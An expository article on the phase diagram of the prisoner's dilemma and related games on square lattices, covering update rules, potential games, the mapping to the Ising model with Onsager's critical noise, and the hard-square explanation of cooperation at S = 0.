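# Phase diagram of the prisoner's dilemma on lattices: when cooperation or defection fills the population

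## The game, the lattice and the meaning of a phase

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later gave it its name and the story of the two prisoners. In the lattice version, many players sit on a regular grid. Each plays with their nearest neighbours and from time to time reconsiders whether to cooperate or defect. Sometimes cooperation spreads until it fills the grid, sometimes defection does, and sometimes the two coexist for as long as the simulation runs. A phase diagram shows which of these outcomes follows from which payoffs and from how much error in the players' choices. Most of the people who draw these diagrams are physicists, and they took their vocabulary from the study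 of melting ice and magnets.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) give a numerical example of the game in *Evolutionary game theory*. The entries are the payoffs to the player who chooses the row.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

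### Four games on one map

The four payoffs have standard letters. R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P the punishment for mutual defection. When one player defects on a cooperator, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). A prisoner's dilemma is any game with T > R > P > S.

Subtracting P from every payoff and then dividing by R − P gives R = 1 and P = 0 in every game where mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. The table above becomes T = 2, S = −0.5. Only T and S now differ between games, so each game is a point on a plane with T on one axis and S on the other. Roca and colleagues point out that for players who make errors, rescaling the payoffs has the same effect as changing the amount of error. A noise level can therefore be interpreted, or compared between papers, only if its payoff scale is known.

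The lines T = 1 and S = 0 cut the plane into four games.

| Game | Region | Equilibria | Outcome in a well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > 1, S < 0 | Both defect | All defect |
| Stag hunt | T < 1, S < 0 | Both cooperate, or both defect | All cooperate or all defect, depending on the start |
| Hawk-dove (snowdrift) | T > 1, S > 0 | One cooperates and the other defects; also a mixed equilibrium | A stable mixture |
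| Harmony | T < 1, S > 0 | Both cooperate | All cooperate |

The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone, which leaves the other with little. Roca and colleagues give it the payoffs R = 6, S = 1, T = 5, P = 2. Players have no reason to exploit a cooperator, since 6 is more than 5, but they may fear being the only one to hunt the stag. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a blocked road. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. They are therefore tempted to exploit a cooperator, but don't have the stag hunters' fear of cooperating alone. The prisoner's dilemma has both the temptation and the fear, which makes it the hardest of the four games for cooperation.

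Many papers study only a single line through the plane, most often the border S = 0 with T = b above 1. This is the "weak" prisoner's dilemma, in which a cooperator facing a defector does no worse than a defector would. *If players are sparse social dilemmas are too* (2012) uses one parameter r for each of the other two dilemmas, with T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r for the snowdrift game and T = r and S = −r for the stag hunt. A threshold on one such line is a single point on a phase boundary and gives little information about the boundary's direction.

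### What happens without a lattice

To see what the lattice changes, one needs the result without it. Take a very large population in which everyone meets opponents at random. Let ρ be the share of cooperators and z the number of games each player plays. With R = 1 and P = 0, the average incomes that Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, write down become

$$U_C = z[\rho + S(1-\rho)], \qquad U_D = zT\rho .$$

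The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, lets a strategy grow in proportion to the gap between its income and the population's average income. For two strategies it comes to

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \rho(1-\rho)(U_C-U_D) = z\,\rho(1-\rho)\,[(1-T)\rho + S(1-\rho)].$$

In the prisoner's dilemma 1 − T and S are both negative, so the bracket is negative at every ρ between 0 and 1. Cooperators therefore decline from any starting share below 100 per cent, even 99 per cent. A population with no defectors does not change, because the factor 1 − ρ is zero. For T = 2 and S = −0.5 the bracket equals −(1 + ρ)/2, so a cooperator earns about half a unit less per game than a defector when cooperators are rare, and about one unit less when they are common.

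Very little of this hangs on the exact equation. Szabó and Fáth also work out the case in which players copy one another with errors. The income difference then sits inside a hyperbolic tangent, which changes its size and leaves its sign alone, and defection still takes over at every z and every noise level. The answer is slightly different if players can try a strategy that nobody around them uses. Errors then keep a few cooperators in being, and their share solves

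$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+\exp\{z[(T-1)\rho - S(1-\rho)]/K\}},$$

where K is the noise. With T = 2, S = −0.5 and four games each, this gives roughly 10 per cent cooperators at K = 1 and about 3 in 10,000 at K = 0.25. However large K becomes, the share never passes one half, and at that end players are simply tossing coins.

In the stag hunt 1 − T is positive while S is still negative, so the bracket changes sign at

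$$\rho^* = \frac{S}{S+T-1}.$$

Above ρ\*, cooperators earn more and take over; below it, they vanish. The payoffs 6, 1, 5, 2 put the threshold at one half. Szabó and Fáth use a harsher stag hunt, which raises the threshold to two thirds: players get 5 each when both hunt stag, 4 each when both hunt hare, 3 for hunting hare alone and 0 for hunting stag alone. The same formula gives the equilibrium of the hawk-dove game, which is stable because whichever strategy is rare earns more than the other.

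Roca and colleagues list the assumptions behind the replicator equation: an infinite population, random meetings, no mutation, and growth linear in the payoff difference. On a lattice, meetings are no longer random. Each player faces the same few neighbours repeatedly, and cooperators can end up next to other cooperators far more often than they would by chance.

### Four neighbours and three ways of revising

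The usual lattice is a square grid of L × L sites with one player on each. The right edge connects to the left and the top to the bottom, so nobody lives on a boundary. A player has four neighbours, makes the same choice against all of them, and adds up the four payoffs. With n cooperating neighbours,

$$U_C(n) = n + (4-n)S, \qquad U_D(n) = nT .$$

In a prisoner's dilemma, a defector's payoff is larger than a cooperator's for every number n of cooperating neighbours from 0 to 4, so no player gains by switching to cooperation on her own. If cooperation survives, it does so through error or because players respond to something other than the change in their own payoff. Its survival therefore depends heavily on the rule by which players revise their strategies, and most of the literature uses one of three rules.

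Under the **myopic update** a player x, picked at random, compares her income U_x with the income U′_x that she would have after switching while her neighbours stayed as they were. She switches with probability

$$W = \frac{1}{1+\exp[(U_x-U_x')/K]} .$$

Economists know this as the logit rule, and physicists as Glauber dynamics, from the Ising model of a magnet.

Under **noisy imitation** she picks one neighbour y at random and takes over y's strategy with probability

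$$W = \frac{1}{1+\exp[(U_x-U_y)/K]} .$$

The formulas differ by one symbol. Szabó, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) ran both on the same lattice with the same payoffs in *Ordering in spatial evolutionary games for pairwise collective strategy updates*. In both formulas, K sets how often a player makes the choice with the lower payoff. As K approaches 0, the probability of this choice also approaches 0. At K = 0.25, the value in their simulations, she accepts a loss of one unit about 2 times in 100, compared with 27 times at K = 1. When K is very large, the payoffs have almost no effect on her choice.

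**Unconditional imitation** has no noise. The player copies the neighbour with the highest income if that income is higher than her own. Nowak and May used this rule in the 1992 simulations that drew attention to games on lattices, and they had all players revise simultaneously. With the two noisy rules, simulators normally let one random player revise at a time and count L² such attempts as one step. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) gives typical sizes of L = 400 to 7,200 and relaxation times of 1,000 to a million steps.

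A small example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Take a mild prisoner's dilemma, T = 1.2 and S = −0.1, with K = 0.25, and a straight border between a block of defectors and a block of cooperators:

```
D  D  D  C  C  C
D  D  D  C  C  C
D  D  x  y  C  C      x defects, y cooperates
D  D  D  C  C  C
D  D  D  C  C  C
```

Player x has one cooperating neighbour and earns T = 1.2. Player y has three and earns 3 + S = 2.9. If x switched to cooperation, she would earn 1 + 3S = 0.7. If y switched to defection, she would earn 3T = 3.6.

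Under the myopic rule, the exponent for x is (1.2 − 0.7)/0.25 = 2, so x becomes a cooperator with probability 1/(1 + e²), about 0.12. For y the exponent is (2.9 − 3.6)/0.25 = −2.8, so y becomes a defector with probability about 0.94.

Under noisy imitation, player x picks y as her model one time in four. The exponent is then (1.2 − 2.9)/0.25 = −6.8, so x almost surely copies y. Her other three neighbours defect like her, so copying them changes nothing. Player y also picks x one time in four, but then copies her with a probability of only about 0.001. Under unconditional imitation, x is certain to copy y. Player y keeps cooperating because her best-paid neighbour is the cooperator on her right, who has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4.

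| Rule | Chance that x turns cooperator | Chance that y turns defector |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic update | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Noisy imitation | 0.25 | 0.0003 |
| Unconditional imitation | 1 | 0 |

So with the same payoffs, defection advances across the same border under the first rule, and cooperation advances under the other two. A myopic player compares the payoffs of two strategies at one site, while an imitator compares the payoffs at two different sites. Player y earns more because she lives among cooperators, but x attributes this advantage to y's strategy. The difference between the rules shrinks at higher noise. With K = 2, the imitation figures become about 0.18 and 0.07, and the myopic ones 0.44 and 0.59.

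Unlike a myopic player, an imitator can only adopt a strategy that some neighbour already plays, so cooperation cannot return once the last cooperator has gone. Szabó and Fáth call rules with this restriction non-innovative. Under the myopic rule with K above 0, a player surrounded by defectors can still switch to cooperation by error, so the population can leave any state.

### Phases and the borders between them

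A phase in a lattice game is a range of payoffs and noise over which a very large population settles into one kind of arrangement, much as water at ordinary pressure is solid below 0 °C and liquid above it. A small change in payoffs or noise changes the kind of arrangement only when it crosses the border between two phases. In the homogeneous cooperator phase, all or nearly all players end up cooperating, and in the homogeneous defector phase they end up defecting. In the coexistence phase, both strategies persist without a fixed pattern. In the chessboard phase, cooperators and defectors alternate like the squares of a chessboard.

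An order parameter is a number that distinguishes phases. The share of cooperators, ρ, is enough for the homogeneous phases but not for the chessboard, because ρ is one half both on a perfect chessboard and in a population that chooses by tossing coins. Szabó and colleagues therefore divide the sites into "white" and "black" squares, measure the share of cooperators on each colour, and take the difference |ρ_A − ρ_B|, which is 1 on a perfect chessboard and 0 where there is no such order.

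The border between two phases can be a first-order or a continuous transition. Freezing is a familiar first-order transition. The properties of water jump at the border, and either phase can persist past it. For example, clean, still water can stay liquid several degrees below zero until a first crystal forms. On the lattice, the share of cooperators jumps at a first-order transition, and the all-cooperate and all-defect phases can each persist for a while past the border. In a continuous transition there is no jump. A magnet, for instance, weakens as it warms and gradually reaches zero magnetisation at a definite temperature.

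The well-mixed population has one continuous transition and one discontinuous transition. The transition lines are S = 0 and T = 1 respectively, as *Spatial social dilemmas* (2015) notes. If T stays at 1.5 while S falls from the hawk-dove game towards the prisoner's dilemma, the stable share of cooperators, S/(S + T − 1), shrinks continuously to zero. It is 0.5 at S = 0.5, about 0.17 at S = 0.1, about 0.02 at S = 0.01, and zero at S = 0. If S instead stays at −0.1 while T rises from the stag hunt, a population that started with everyone cooperating stays that way while T is below 1, although the share of cooperators it needs to recover from a disturbance rises towards 100 per cent. Once T passes 1, a single defector is enough to end cooperation, and ρ drops from 1 to 0. Lowering T again does not bring the cooperators back. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Populations with Conflicting Interactions*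 (2009) bases its definitions on this contrast. A transition is first-order if stable resting points appear or disappear in remote places, and second-order, or continuous, if they move without a jump but change speed abruptly at the threshold.

Many of the continuous transitions in lattice games end in an absorbing state, one that the update rule can enter and never leave. An infection that nobody carries any more is in such a state, and so is a forest fire that has gone out. Under either imitation rule, all-cooperate and all-defect are both absorbing. Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, found continuous transitions into both of them as they varied the temptation to defect. Near such a threshold the vanishing strategy's share follows a power law,

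$$\rho \propto |p-p_c|^{\beta},$$

where p is whatever the experimenter varies and p_c its critical value. According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, the exponent in most models of this family is about 0.584, the value for directed percolation, a class of spreading processes to which simple epidemic models also belong. In practical terms, each halving of the distance to the threshold cuts the share of the dying strategy by about a third.

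Identifying phases by simulation raises two difficulties. First, any finite lattice under imitation eventually falls into one of the absorbing states, so strictly speaking coexistence never lasts. But the time this takes grows very rapidly with the size of the lattice, so "coexistence" is a claim about large populations. Second, near a first-order border, a run that starts from a random mixture can settle into the less stable of two phases, even on a big lattice. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* shows this happening in a public goods game, a many-player relative of the prisoner's dilemma, and recommends specially prepared starting states as a check. In a two-strategy game, that can mean putting a block of each phase side by side and seeing which one advances.

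### The best arrangement, and two meanings of "tragedy"

The arrangement that gives the population the highest total payoff depends on whether T + S is above or below 2. Every payoff comes from a link between two neighbours. Two linked cooperators earn 2 between them, a cooperator and a defector earn T + S, and two defectors earn 0. If T + S is below 2, full cooperation is best because every link yields the maximum of 2. Each player has four links, each shared with one neighbour, so the average payoff is 4 per player. If T + S is above 2, the best arrangement is a chessboard of cooperators and defectors, where every link is mixed and the average payoff is 2(T + S). Szabó and Szolnoki (2011), in *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, draw the border between these cases, T + S = 2, on the T–S plane.

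The chessboard half of the argument depends on the square grid. On a triangular lattice, where three players can all be neighbours of one another, two of the three must make the same choice, so not every link can be mixed.

Full cooperation is the optimum throughout the stag hunt, where T + S is always below 1, and in the standard prisoner's dilemma with T = 2 and S = −0.5, but not in every prisoner's dilemma. At T = 2.5 and S = −0.2, a chessboard averages 4.6 per player against 4 for full cooperation, though each defector gets 10 and each cooperator loses 0.8. A cooperator would get 0 by defecting instead, so selfish players will not maintain the pattern. If the same two people played repeatedly, they could take turns defecting and each earn (T + S)/2 per round on average, and Szabó and colleagues describe the chessboard as a spatial substitute for taking turns. The common snowdrift line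 T = 1 + r, S = 1 − r lies exactly on the border between the two optima, T + S = 2, where a link between two cooperators yields the same total payoff as a link between a cooperator and a defector.

When everybody defects, everybody earns 0. Szabó and Szolnoki, like many others who write about lattice games, call this state the "tragedy of the commons". Hardin (1968) had earlier used the phrase, in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, for a pasture open to all, on which each herdsman keeps as many cattle as he can. The owner of an extra animal gets the whole benefit, while everyone shares the loss of forage, so each herdsman keeps adding animals until the grass is gone. Hardin's later encyclopedia entry, *Tragedy of the Commons*, gives a real case. Satellite pictures from 1974 showed a dark patch of 390 square miles in northern Africa, which turned out to be a fenced ranch with plenty of grass. Its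 owners grazed one fifth of it each year and rested the remainder. Outside the fence, on land that nobody owned, herds had stripped the ground.

Payoffs in the lattice game are fixed, so defection, however long it lasts, doesn't reduce them the way overgrazing depletes a pasture. If all the defectors switched to cooperation at once, they would each earn 4 in the next round, whereas herdsmen who stopped overgrazing after the grass was gone would have to wait for it to grow back. The all-defector state can also be permanent, but under imitation this is because no cooperator remains to copy. A single new cooperator would give players someone to copy, though cooperation might not spread.

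Whether the wider use of "tragedy of the commons" is a mistake is partly a matter of taste. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, report that some biologists would keep the phrase for competition over an external resource, but they extend it to "social goods", which exist only because individuals cooperate or hold back from conflict. They also distinguish a collapsing tragedy, in which selfishness destroys the resource or social good, from a component tragedy, in which selfishness lowers the group's success but some of the resource or good remains. By these definitions, the all-defector lattice is the collapse of a social good, and a coexistence phase with fewer cooperators than would be best is a component tragedy. Neither represents the overgrazing of a shared field. To represent that, a model needs a resource that defection depletes and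 that recovers over time, with payoffs that depend on how much is left.

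## Exact theory for players who weigh only their own payoff

The myopic update, unlike both kinds of imitation, has a formula for how often each arrangement of cooperators and defectors occurs in the long run. The formula combines the potential, an idea from game theory, with the physics of magnets. It determines the phase diagram at low noise for every T and S, and gives the exact noise level at which the jump between cooperation and defection disappears.

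### One number for everybody's incentives

A potential game has a single function of all players' strategies, called the potential. When one player switches strategy and the others keep theirs, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea, and Szabó and Borsos (2015), in *Evolutionary potential games on lattices*, apply it to games between neighbours.

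Most games have no such function. Monderer and Shapley proved that one exists if and only if the switching players' gains add up to zero around every loop of four switches by two players. For the games on the T–S plane there is only one loop to check. Start with both players defecting:

1. The first player switches to cooperation and gains S.
2. The second switches to cooperation and gains 1 − T.
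3. The first returns to defection and gains T − 1.
4. The second returns to defection and gains −S.

The sum is zero for all T and S, so every game on the plane has a potential, including the prisoner's dilemma. Matching pennies does not have one, because its sum is not zero. In that game, one player wins a unit from the other if their two coins match and loses a unit if they differ, so whoever is losing can always gain 2 by turning over their own coin. Four such moves return the coins to their starting position, with a total gain of 8.

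The loop also shows how to build the potential V of a pair. Set it to zero for two defectors. Moving one of them to cooperation adds S, and moving the second adds 1 − T. On a lattice, the potential U of the whole population is the sum over all links between neighbours,

$$U = S\,n_{CD} + (1-T+S)\,n_{CC},$$

where n_CD is the number of links between a cooperator and a defector and n_CC the number between two cooperators.

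We can check this on the straight border from the previous section, with T = 1.2 and S = −0.1. Defector x, who had one cooperating neighbour, would have lost 0.5 by switching. Before the switch, her four links contribute a total of S = −0.1 to the potential. After it, three links contribute S each and the fourth contributes 1 − T + S = −0.3, for a total of −0.6, so the potential also falls by 0.5.

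It is tempting to read the potential as a measure of how well the population is doing, but it can rank arrangements in the opposite order. For the standard prisoner's dilemma with T = 2 and S = −0.5, the two quantities are:

| Link between | Potential of the link | Total payoff of the two players |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | −1.5 | 2 |
| A cooperator and a defector | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Two defectors | 0 | 0 |

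The reason is that the potential only counts what a player's switch does to herself. Szabó and Borsos split the payoff table into separate parts, and the part that depends only on the other player's choice drops out of the potential altogether. In this example, a player who moves from cooperation to defection gains 0.75 per link, averaged over the neighbour's two possible choices, and costs that neighbour 1.75. The 1.75 appears nowhere in U. (Players with some concern for others would take it into account, which shifts the whole diagram.)

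### From incentives to probabilities

Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, connected games on a lattice with statistical physics. If players revise one at a time by the logit rule and the game has a potential, then in the long run an arrangement s of the whole population occurs with probability

$$p(s) = \frac{e^{U(s)/K}}{Z},$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution. In a gas or a magnet, low energy makes a state likely and K is the temperature. Here a high potential does the same job and K is the noise.

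The proof compares each switch with its reverse. Suppose a switch changes the player's income, and so the potential, by Δ. Under the myopic rule she makes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/K)) and reverses it with probability 1/(1 + e^(Δ/K)). The ratio of these two probabilities is e^(Δ/K), which is also the ratio of the Boltzmann probabilities of the two arrangements. So in a population that already follows the Boltzmann distribution, every switch happens as often as its reverse, and the distribution does not change. Player x, with Δ = −0.5 and K = 0.25, switches to cooperation with probability 0.12 and back with probability 0.88. The arrangement in which she defects is about 7.4 times as common as the one in which she cooperates, so the two switches happen equally often.

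Since errors can take a finite population from any arrangement to any other, the long-run probabilities don't depend on the starting arrangement. They don't depend much on the form of the errors either. Szabó and Borsos list other rules that lead to the same distribution, including the Metropolis rule, under which a player always accepts a gain and accepts a loss of size d with probability e^(−d/K). Imitation doesn't lead to this distribution, because the population can enter its absorbing states but can't leave them.

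### The diagram at low noise

When K is small, the factor e^(U/K) puts almost all the probability on arrangements where U is as large as possible. These are easy to find on a square grid because every link can be of the same type. Links are all cooperating pairs if everyone cooperates, all defecting pairs if everyone defects, and all mixed pairs if cooperators and defectors alternate in a chessboard pattern. The potentials of these three link types are 1 − T + S, 0 and S, respectively, and the largest determines which arrangement is most likely.

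| Largest potential | Where on the T–S plane | Population at low noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − T + S | T < 1 and S > T − 1 | All cooperate |
| 0 | S < 0 and S < T − 1 | All defect |
| S | T > 1 and S > 0 | Chessboard |

The all-cooperate and all-defect regions meet along the line S = T − 1 for T below 1. S is negative there, so the line lies entirely within the stag hunt. It touches the prisoner's dilemma only at the corner T = 1, S = 0, where the chessboard region also begins. **Under the myopic rule at low noise, the population ends in all-defect everywhere in the prisoner's dilemma (T above 1, S below 0), and the lattice does not help cooperation survive.**

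The lattice does change the stag hunt. In the well-mixed population, cooperators had to start above the threshold ρ\* to take over. On the lattice with a little noise, the long-run outcome depends only on the payoffs, not on the starting share of cooperators. On the line S = T − 1, ρ\* equals one half and neither strategy is risk dominant.

Szabó and Szolnoki simulated selfish myopic players at K = 0.25 on lattices with L of at least 400, usually starting from a random half-and-half mixture. They found these three phases and a first-order transition along S = T − 1. They repeated the runs at several noise levels and found that the borders approached the zero-noise lines as K fell. Szabó and colleagues had earlier also found a first-order transition in the stag hunt, and chessboard order only in the hawk-dove game.

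### The same problem as a magnet

To find out what happens at higher noise, it helps to translate the game into the Ising model. Wilhelm Lenz proposed this model of magnetism, and his student Ernst Ising solved it for a chain of atoms. Each site carries a "spin" σ that points up (+1) or down (−1). Its energy is

$$H = -J\sum_{\text{links}}\sigma_x\sigma_y - h\sum_{\text{sites}}\sigma_x .$$

A positive J makes neighbouring spins align, as in an iron magnet, and a negative J makes them point in opposite directions. The field h pushes all spins the same way, up if h is positive.

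Let σ = +1 stand for defection and −1 for cooperation. Each player has z links, so each link carries a share h/z of the field for each of its two players. Up to a constant c, the potential of a link must then satisfy

- two defectors: J + 2h/z + c = 0,
- a cooperator and a defector: −J + c = S,
- two cooperators: J − 2h/z + c = 1 − T + S.

Subtracting the third line from the first gives h, and adding them and using the second gives J:

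$$J = \frac{1-T-S}{4}, \qquad \frac{h}{z} = \frac{T-1-S}{4}.$$

With four neighbours, h is T − 1 − S. A positive h favours defection, and in the prisoner's dilemma h is always positive because T > 1 and S < 0. Szabó and Borsos give the same two formulas but write that the "tragedy" occurs for negative h. That sign cannot be right with defection as spin up. For instance, at T = 2 and S = −0.5, h is 1.5 and the population defects.

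J measures how much players gain from making the same choice as their neighbours, and h measures how strongly the payoffs favour defection, averaged over a neighbour's two choices. On the line S = T − 1, h is zero. Where T is below 1 on this line, J is positive and the population behaves like a magnet with no external field, which can point up or down. Where T is above 1, the line continues into the hawk-dove game, J is negative, and cooperators and defectors alternate in a chessboard pattern.

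### Where noise ends the jump

Heat a magnet enough and it stops being a magnet. Something similar happens to the jump between cooperation and defection, and the exact temperature is known because Lars Onsager solved the square-lattice Ising model without a field in 1944. Its critical temperature is 2J/ln(1 + √2). On the line S = T − 1 the coupling J is (1 − T)/2, so the critical noise is

$$K_c = \frac{1-T}{\ln(1+\sqrt2)} \approx 1.135\,(1-T).$$

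Below K_c, a large population on the line has two possible states, one with mostly cooperators and the other with mostly defectors. Onsager's solution gives both shares,

$$\rho_\pm = \tfrac12(1\pm m), \qquad m = \left[1-\sinh^{-4}\!\left(\frac{2J}{K}\right)\right]^{1/8},$$

where sinh⁻⁴ means one over the fourth power of the hyperbolic sine. Take T = 0.5 and S = −0.5, which gives J = 0.25 and K_c ≈ 0.567.

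| Noise K | Share of cooperators just on the cooperative side of the line | Just on the defecting side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 |
| 0.40 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 0.50 | 0.956 | 0.044 |
| 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.567 and above | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At K = 0.25 the jump is almost complete, and the few exceptions are mostly lone errors. A single defector among cooperators gives up 4(1 − T) = 2 units of payoff, so the probability of such an error is about e^(−2/0.25), or 3 in 10,000. As K approaches 0.567, errors form clusters and the two states quickly become alike. Above K_c, a population crossing the line changes smoothly from mostly cooperating to mostly defecting, passing through one half.

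Noise shortens the first-order line but leaves it at S = T − 1. On this line, a pair of cooperators and a pair of defectors have the same potential, so swapping the two labels throughout the population leaves every probability unchanged, and neither phase is favored at any K. The payoffs still differ greatly, since each player gets 4 when all cooperate and 0 when all defect. At low noise, a tiny change in T or S across the line can therefore reduce the average payoff from nearly 4 to nearly 0.

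Solving the formula for K_c for T gives the end of the line at a fixed noise level, T = 1 − K ln(1 + √2). At K = 0.25, the value in the simulations, the jump ends near T = 0.78 and S = −0.22. From there to the corner at T = 1, the jump is replaced by a steep slope that becomes gentler towards the corner. At the corner, both J and h are zero. Cooperation and defection pay a player the same whatever her neighbours do, so she chooses either with probability 1/2 at every noise level. On the other side, in the hawk-dove game, chessboard order begins at T = 1.22 on the same diagonal. The corner where three phases meet at zero noise therefore becomes a disordered gap at finite noise. Szabó and Szolnoki also saw the sharp phases blur at finite noise, over a width proportional to K around the edges of the chessboard region.

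Several simulations have tested the magnetic formula. Szabó and colleagues used an anti-coordination game, in which two players get 1 each for opposite choices and nothing for the same choice. The potential gives J = −1/2 and a critical noise of 1/ln(1 + √2), about 1.13. The chessboard order they measured followed Onsager's curve, falling to zero at that noise level. Szabó and Borsos found the same agreement at T = 1.5 and S = 0.5. They also simulated two stag hunts just off the line, at T = 0.5 with S = −0.49 and S = −0.499. In these games, the excess of one strategy fell gradually instead of vanishing at a definite noise level. The fall was sharper for the payoffs nearer the line, as expected in a weak field.

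This rules out a first-order border in the prisoner's dilemma at higher noise too. The jump requires h = 0 and a positive J, and h is above zero everywhere in the dilemma. Raising K only moves the end of the line further from the dilemma.

### How long the losing phase can last

The Boltzmann distribution describes the long run, which may take a very long time to reach. Szabó and Borsos followed a 10 × 10 lattice at T = 1.5, S = 0.5 and K = 0.5, where two chessboard patterns are equally good, one with cooperators on the white squares and one with cooperators on the black. The population switched patterns about every 30,000 steps on average, and this time grew exponentially with the lattice's side length. Relabelling the strategies on the black squares turns the model into the stag hunt at T = 0.5, S = −0.5, so a 10 × 10 lattice of stag hunt players would alternate between mostly cooperating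 and mostly defecting at the same rate. A large population would stay in one state too long for anyone to observe a switch.

Past the line, one phase does have the higher potential, but the population still has to find its way there. Suppose that everyone cooperates at T = 0.5 and S = −0.6, where all-defect wins in the long run. A square block of defectors with ℓ players on each side changes the potential by

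$$2\ell(\ell-1)(T-1-S) - 4\ell(1-T) = 0.2\,\ell^2 - 2.2\,\ell .$$

The first term on the left is the gain from the links inside the block, and the second is the loss along its edge. The total keeps falling until the block is between five and six players wide, where it reaches −6. With K = 0.25, a given block of that size is e^(−24) times as likely as no block at all, or about 4 in 100 billion. Cooperation can therefore last a long time on the side of the line where defection is favored, until such a block forms by chance.

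Without any errors, it may hold out forever. Szabó and Borsos used these payoffs in runs where players switched only when it raised their income. From a half-and-half start, the population reached all-defect. From a start with 2 per cent defectors, it returned to cooperation, but when Szabó and Borsos added two rectangular blocks of defectors, the blocks survived. In the hawk-dove game, Szabó and colleagues found that banning losing moves froze the population into small chessboard patches that didn't fit together. With errors allowed, the patches grew in proportion to the square root of time, so a lattice twice as wide took about four times as long to become orderly.

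Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He showed that revising in random order is enough to bring players to the risk-dominant strategy in two-strategy coordination games, even if each player always chooses her best response. But he studied large populations, and size matters because a big enough random mixture will contain some large clusters of defectors by chance, whereas a small lattice may contain none.

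The jump also requires a lattice of at least two dimensions. If players stand in a ring, with two neighbours each, a block of defectors has two ends however long it is. The penalty at its edges therefore doesn't grow with the block, and errors break any order up into long stretches of each strategy. Konno and Ioannides (2018), in *The Exact Solution of Spatial Logit Response Games*, solved this case for all two-strategy games. Their printed formula counts the field term once per player, but it should be counted twice because each player has two neighbours. With this corrected, the share of cooperators at T = 0.5 and K = 0.25 falls smoothly from 0.89 at S = −0.4 to one half at S = −0.5 and 0.06 at S = −0.6. This change becomes a jump only in the limit of no noise. Konno and Ioannides find that, in that limit, players abandon the strategy that would give everyone the highest payoff whenever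 the other one is risk dominant.

The critical noise is higher in a well-mixed population, where each player meets four people drawn afresh from the whole population. The standard mean-field approximation is accurate in this case and gives a critical noise of 4J, which is 1.0 for T = 0.5 and S = −0.5, compared with 0.567 on the lattice. Clusters cannot form in such a population, so close to the line the losing phase can survive indefinitely. The square lattice is unusual because each player has enough neighbours to keep the population in one phase, but few enough that clusters can form and determine which phase it is.

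### Inside the dilemma: the donation game

In the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give her neighbour a benefit b, with b larger than c. Defectors pay nothing and give nothing. On the usual scale the payoffs become T = b/(b − c) and S = −c/(b − c), so T + S is always 1 and J is always zero. A player with four neighbours saves 4c by defecting, whatever the neighbours do. She has no reason to look at them, and her chance of cooperating is

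$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+e^{4c/K}},$$

or 1/(1 + e^(−4S/K)) on the usual scale, where K is the noise measured in the rescaled payoffs. This is a crowd of independent people making independent mistakes. There are no clusters and there is no transition, and with c and K fixed in the original units, the benefit b has no effect at all. Konno and Ioannides prove for the ring that cooperation declines steadily as players respond more strongly to payoffs, and that it vanishes in the limit.

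The exact formula also shows how quickly "all defect" becomes a good description away from the corner. At K = 0.25, the share of cooperators is 31 per cent at S = −0.05, 17 per cent at S = −0.1, 4 per cent at S = −0.2 and 0.03 per cent at S = −0.5. The first two populations are in a prisoner's dilemma and still contain many cooperators, but only because of noise. Reducing K removes these cooperators without crossing any border.

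### The border S = 0 is a special case

The weak prisoner's dilemma behaves differently from the games just below it on the plane. Szabó and colleagues found that about 22.65 per cent of myopic players still cooperated at K = 0.25, however high the temptation was set. They concluded that cooperation survives because a player surrounded by defectors earns zero whether she cooperates or defects.

The potential explains the simulated share of cooperators when S = 0. Mixed links and links between defectors then have potential zero, while a link between two cooperators has the negative value 1 − T. At low noise, cooperators can therefore occupy any sites on the square lattice as long as no two are neighbours, and all such arrangements are equally likely. Physicists know this as the hard-square problem, with particles in place of cooperators. The number of allowed arrangements grows as about 1.503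 to the power of the number of sites, so a 20 × 20 lattice has roughly 10⁷¹, only one of which is all-defect. Baxter, in *Planar lattice gases with nearest-neighbour exclusion*, calculated the average share of occupied sites to some forty decimal places. The value begins 0.22657 and agrees with the simulated share.

The hard-square problem also shows why no chessboard forms there, although a mean-field calculation by Szabó and colleagues had predicted one. If S is not zero, each isolated cooperator multiplies the probability of an arrangement by e^(4S/K), a weight called the activity. According to Baxter, the particles begin to prefer one colour of square when the activity reaches about 3.796. On the border S = 0 the activity is 1, so the cooperators remain scattered over both colours. Reaching 3.796 takes S of about K/3, or 0.083 at K = 0.25. At high temptation, noise therefore moves the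 edge of the chessboard phase away from the prisoner's dilemma and into the hawk-dove game.

The scattered cooperators raise the population's average payoff but earn nothing themselves. Each one gives T to each of its four defecting neighbours, which averages about 0.9T per player. With T = 2 that is 1.8, compared with 4 under full cooperation. The cooperators' share falls sharply if being exploited gives them a negative payoff. At high temptation and K = 0.25, lowering S from 0 to −0.1 cuts their share from 23 to about 11 per cent, and at S = −0.5 only about 3 players in 10,000 cooperate.

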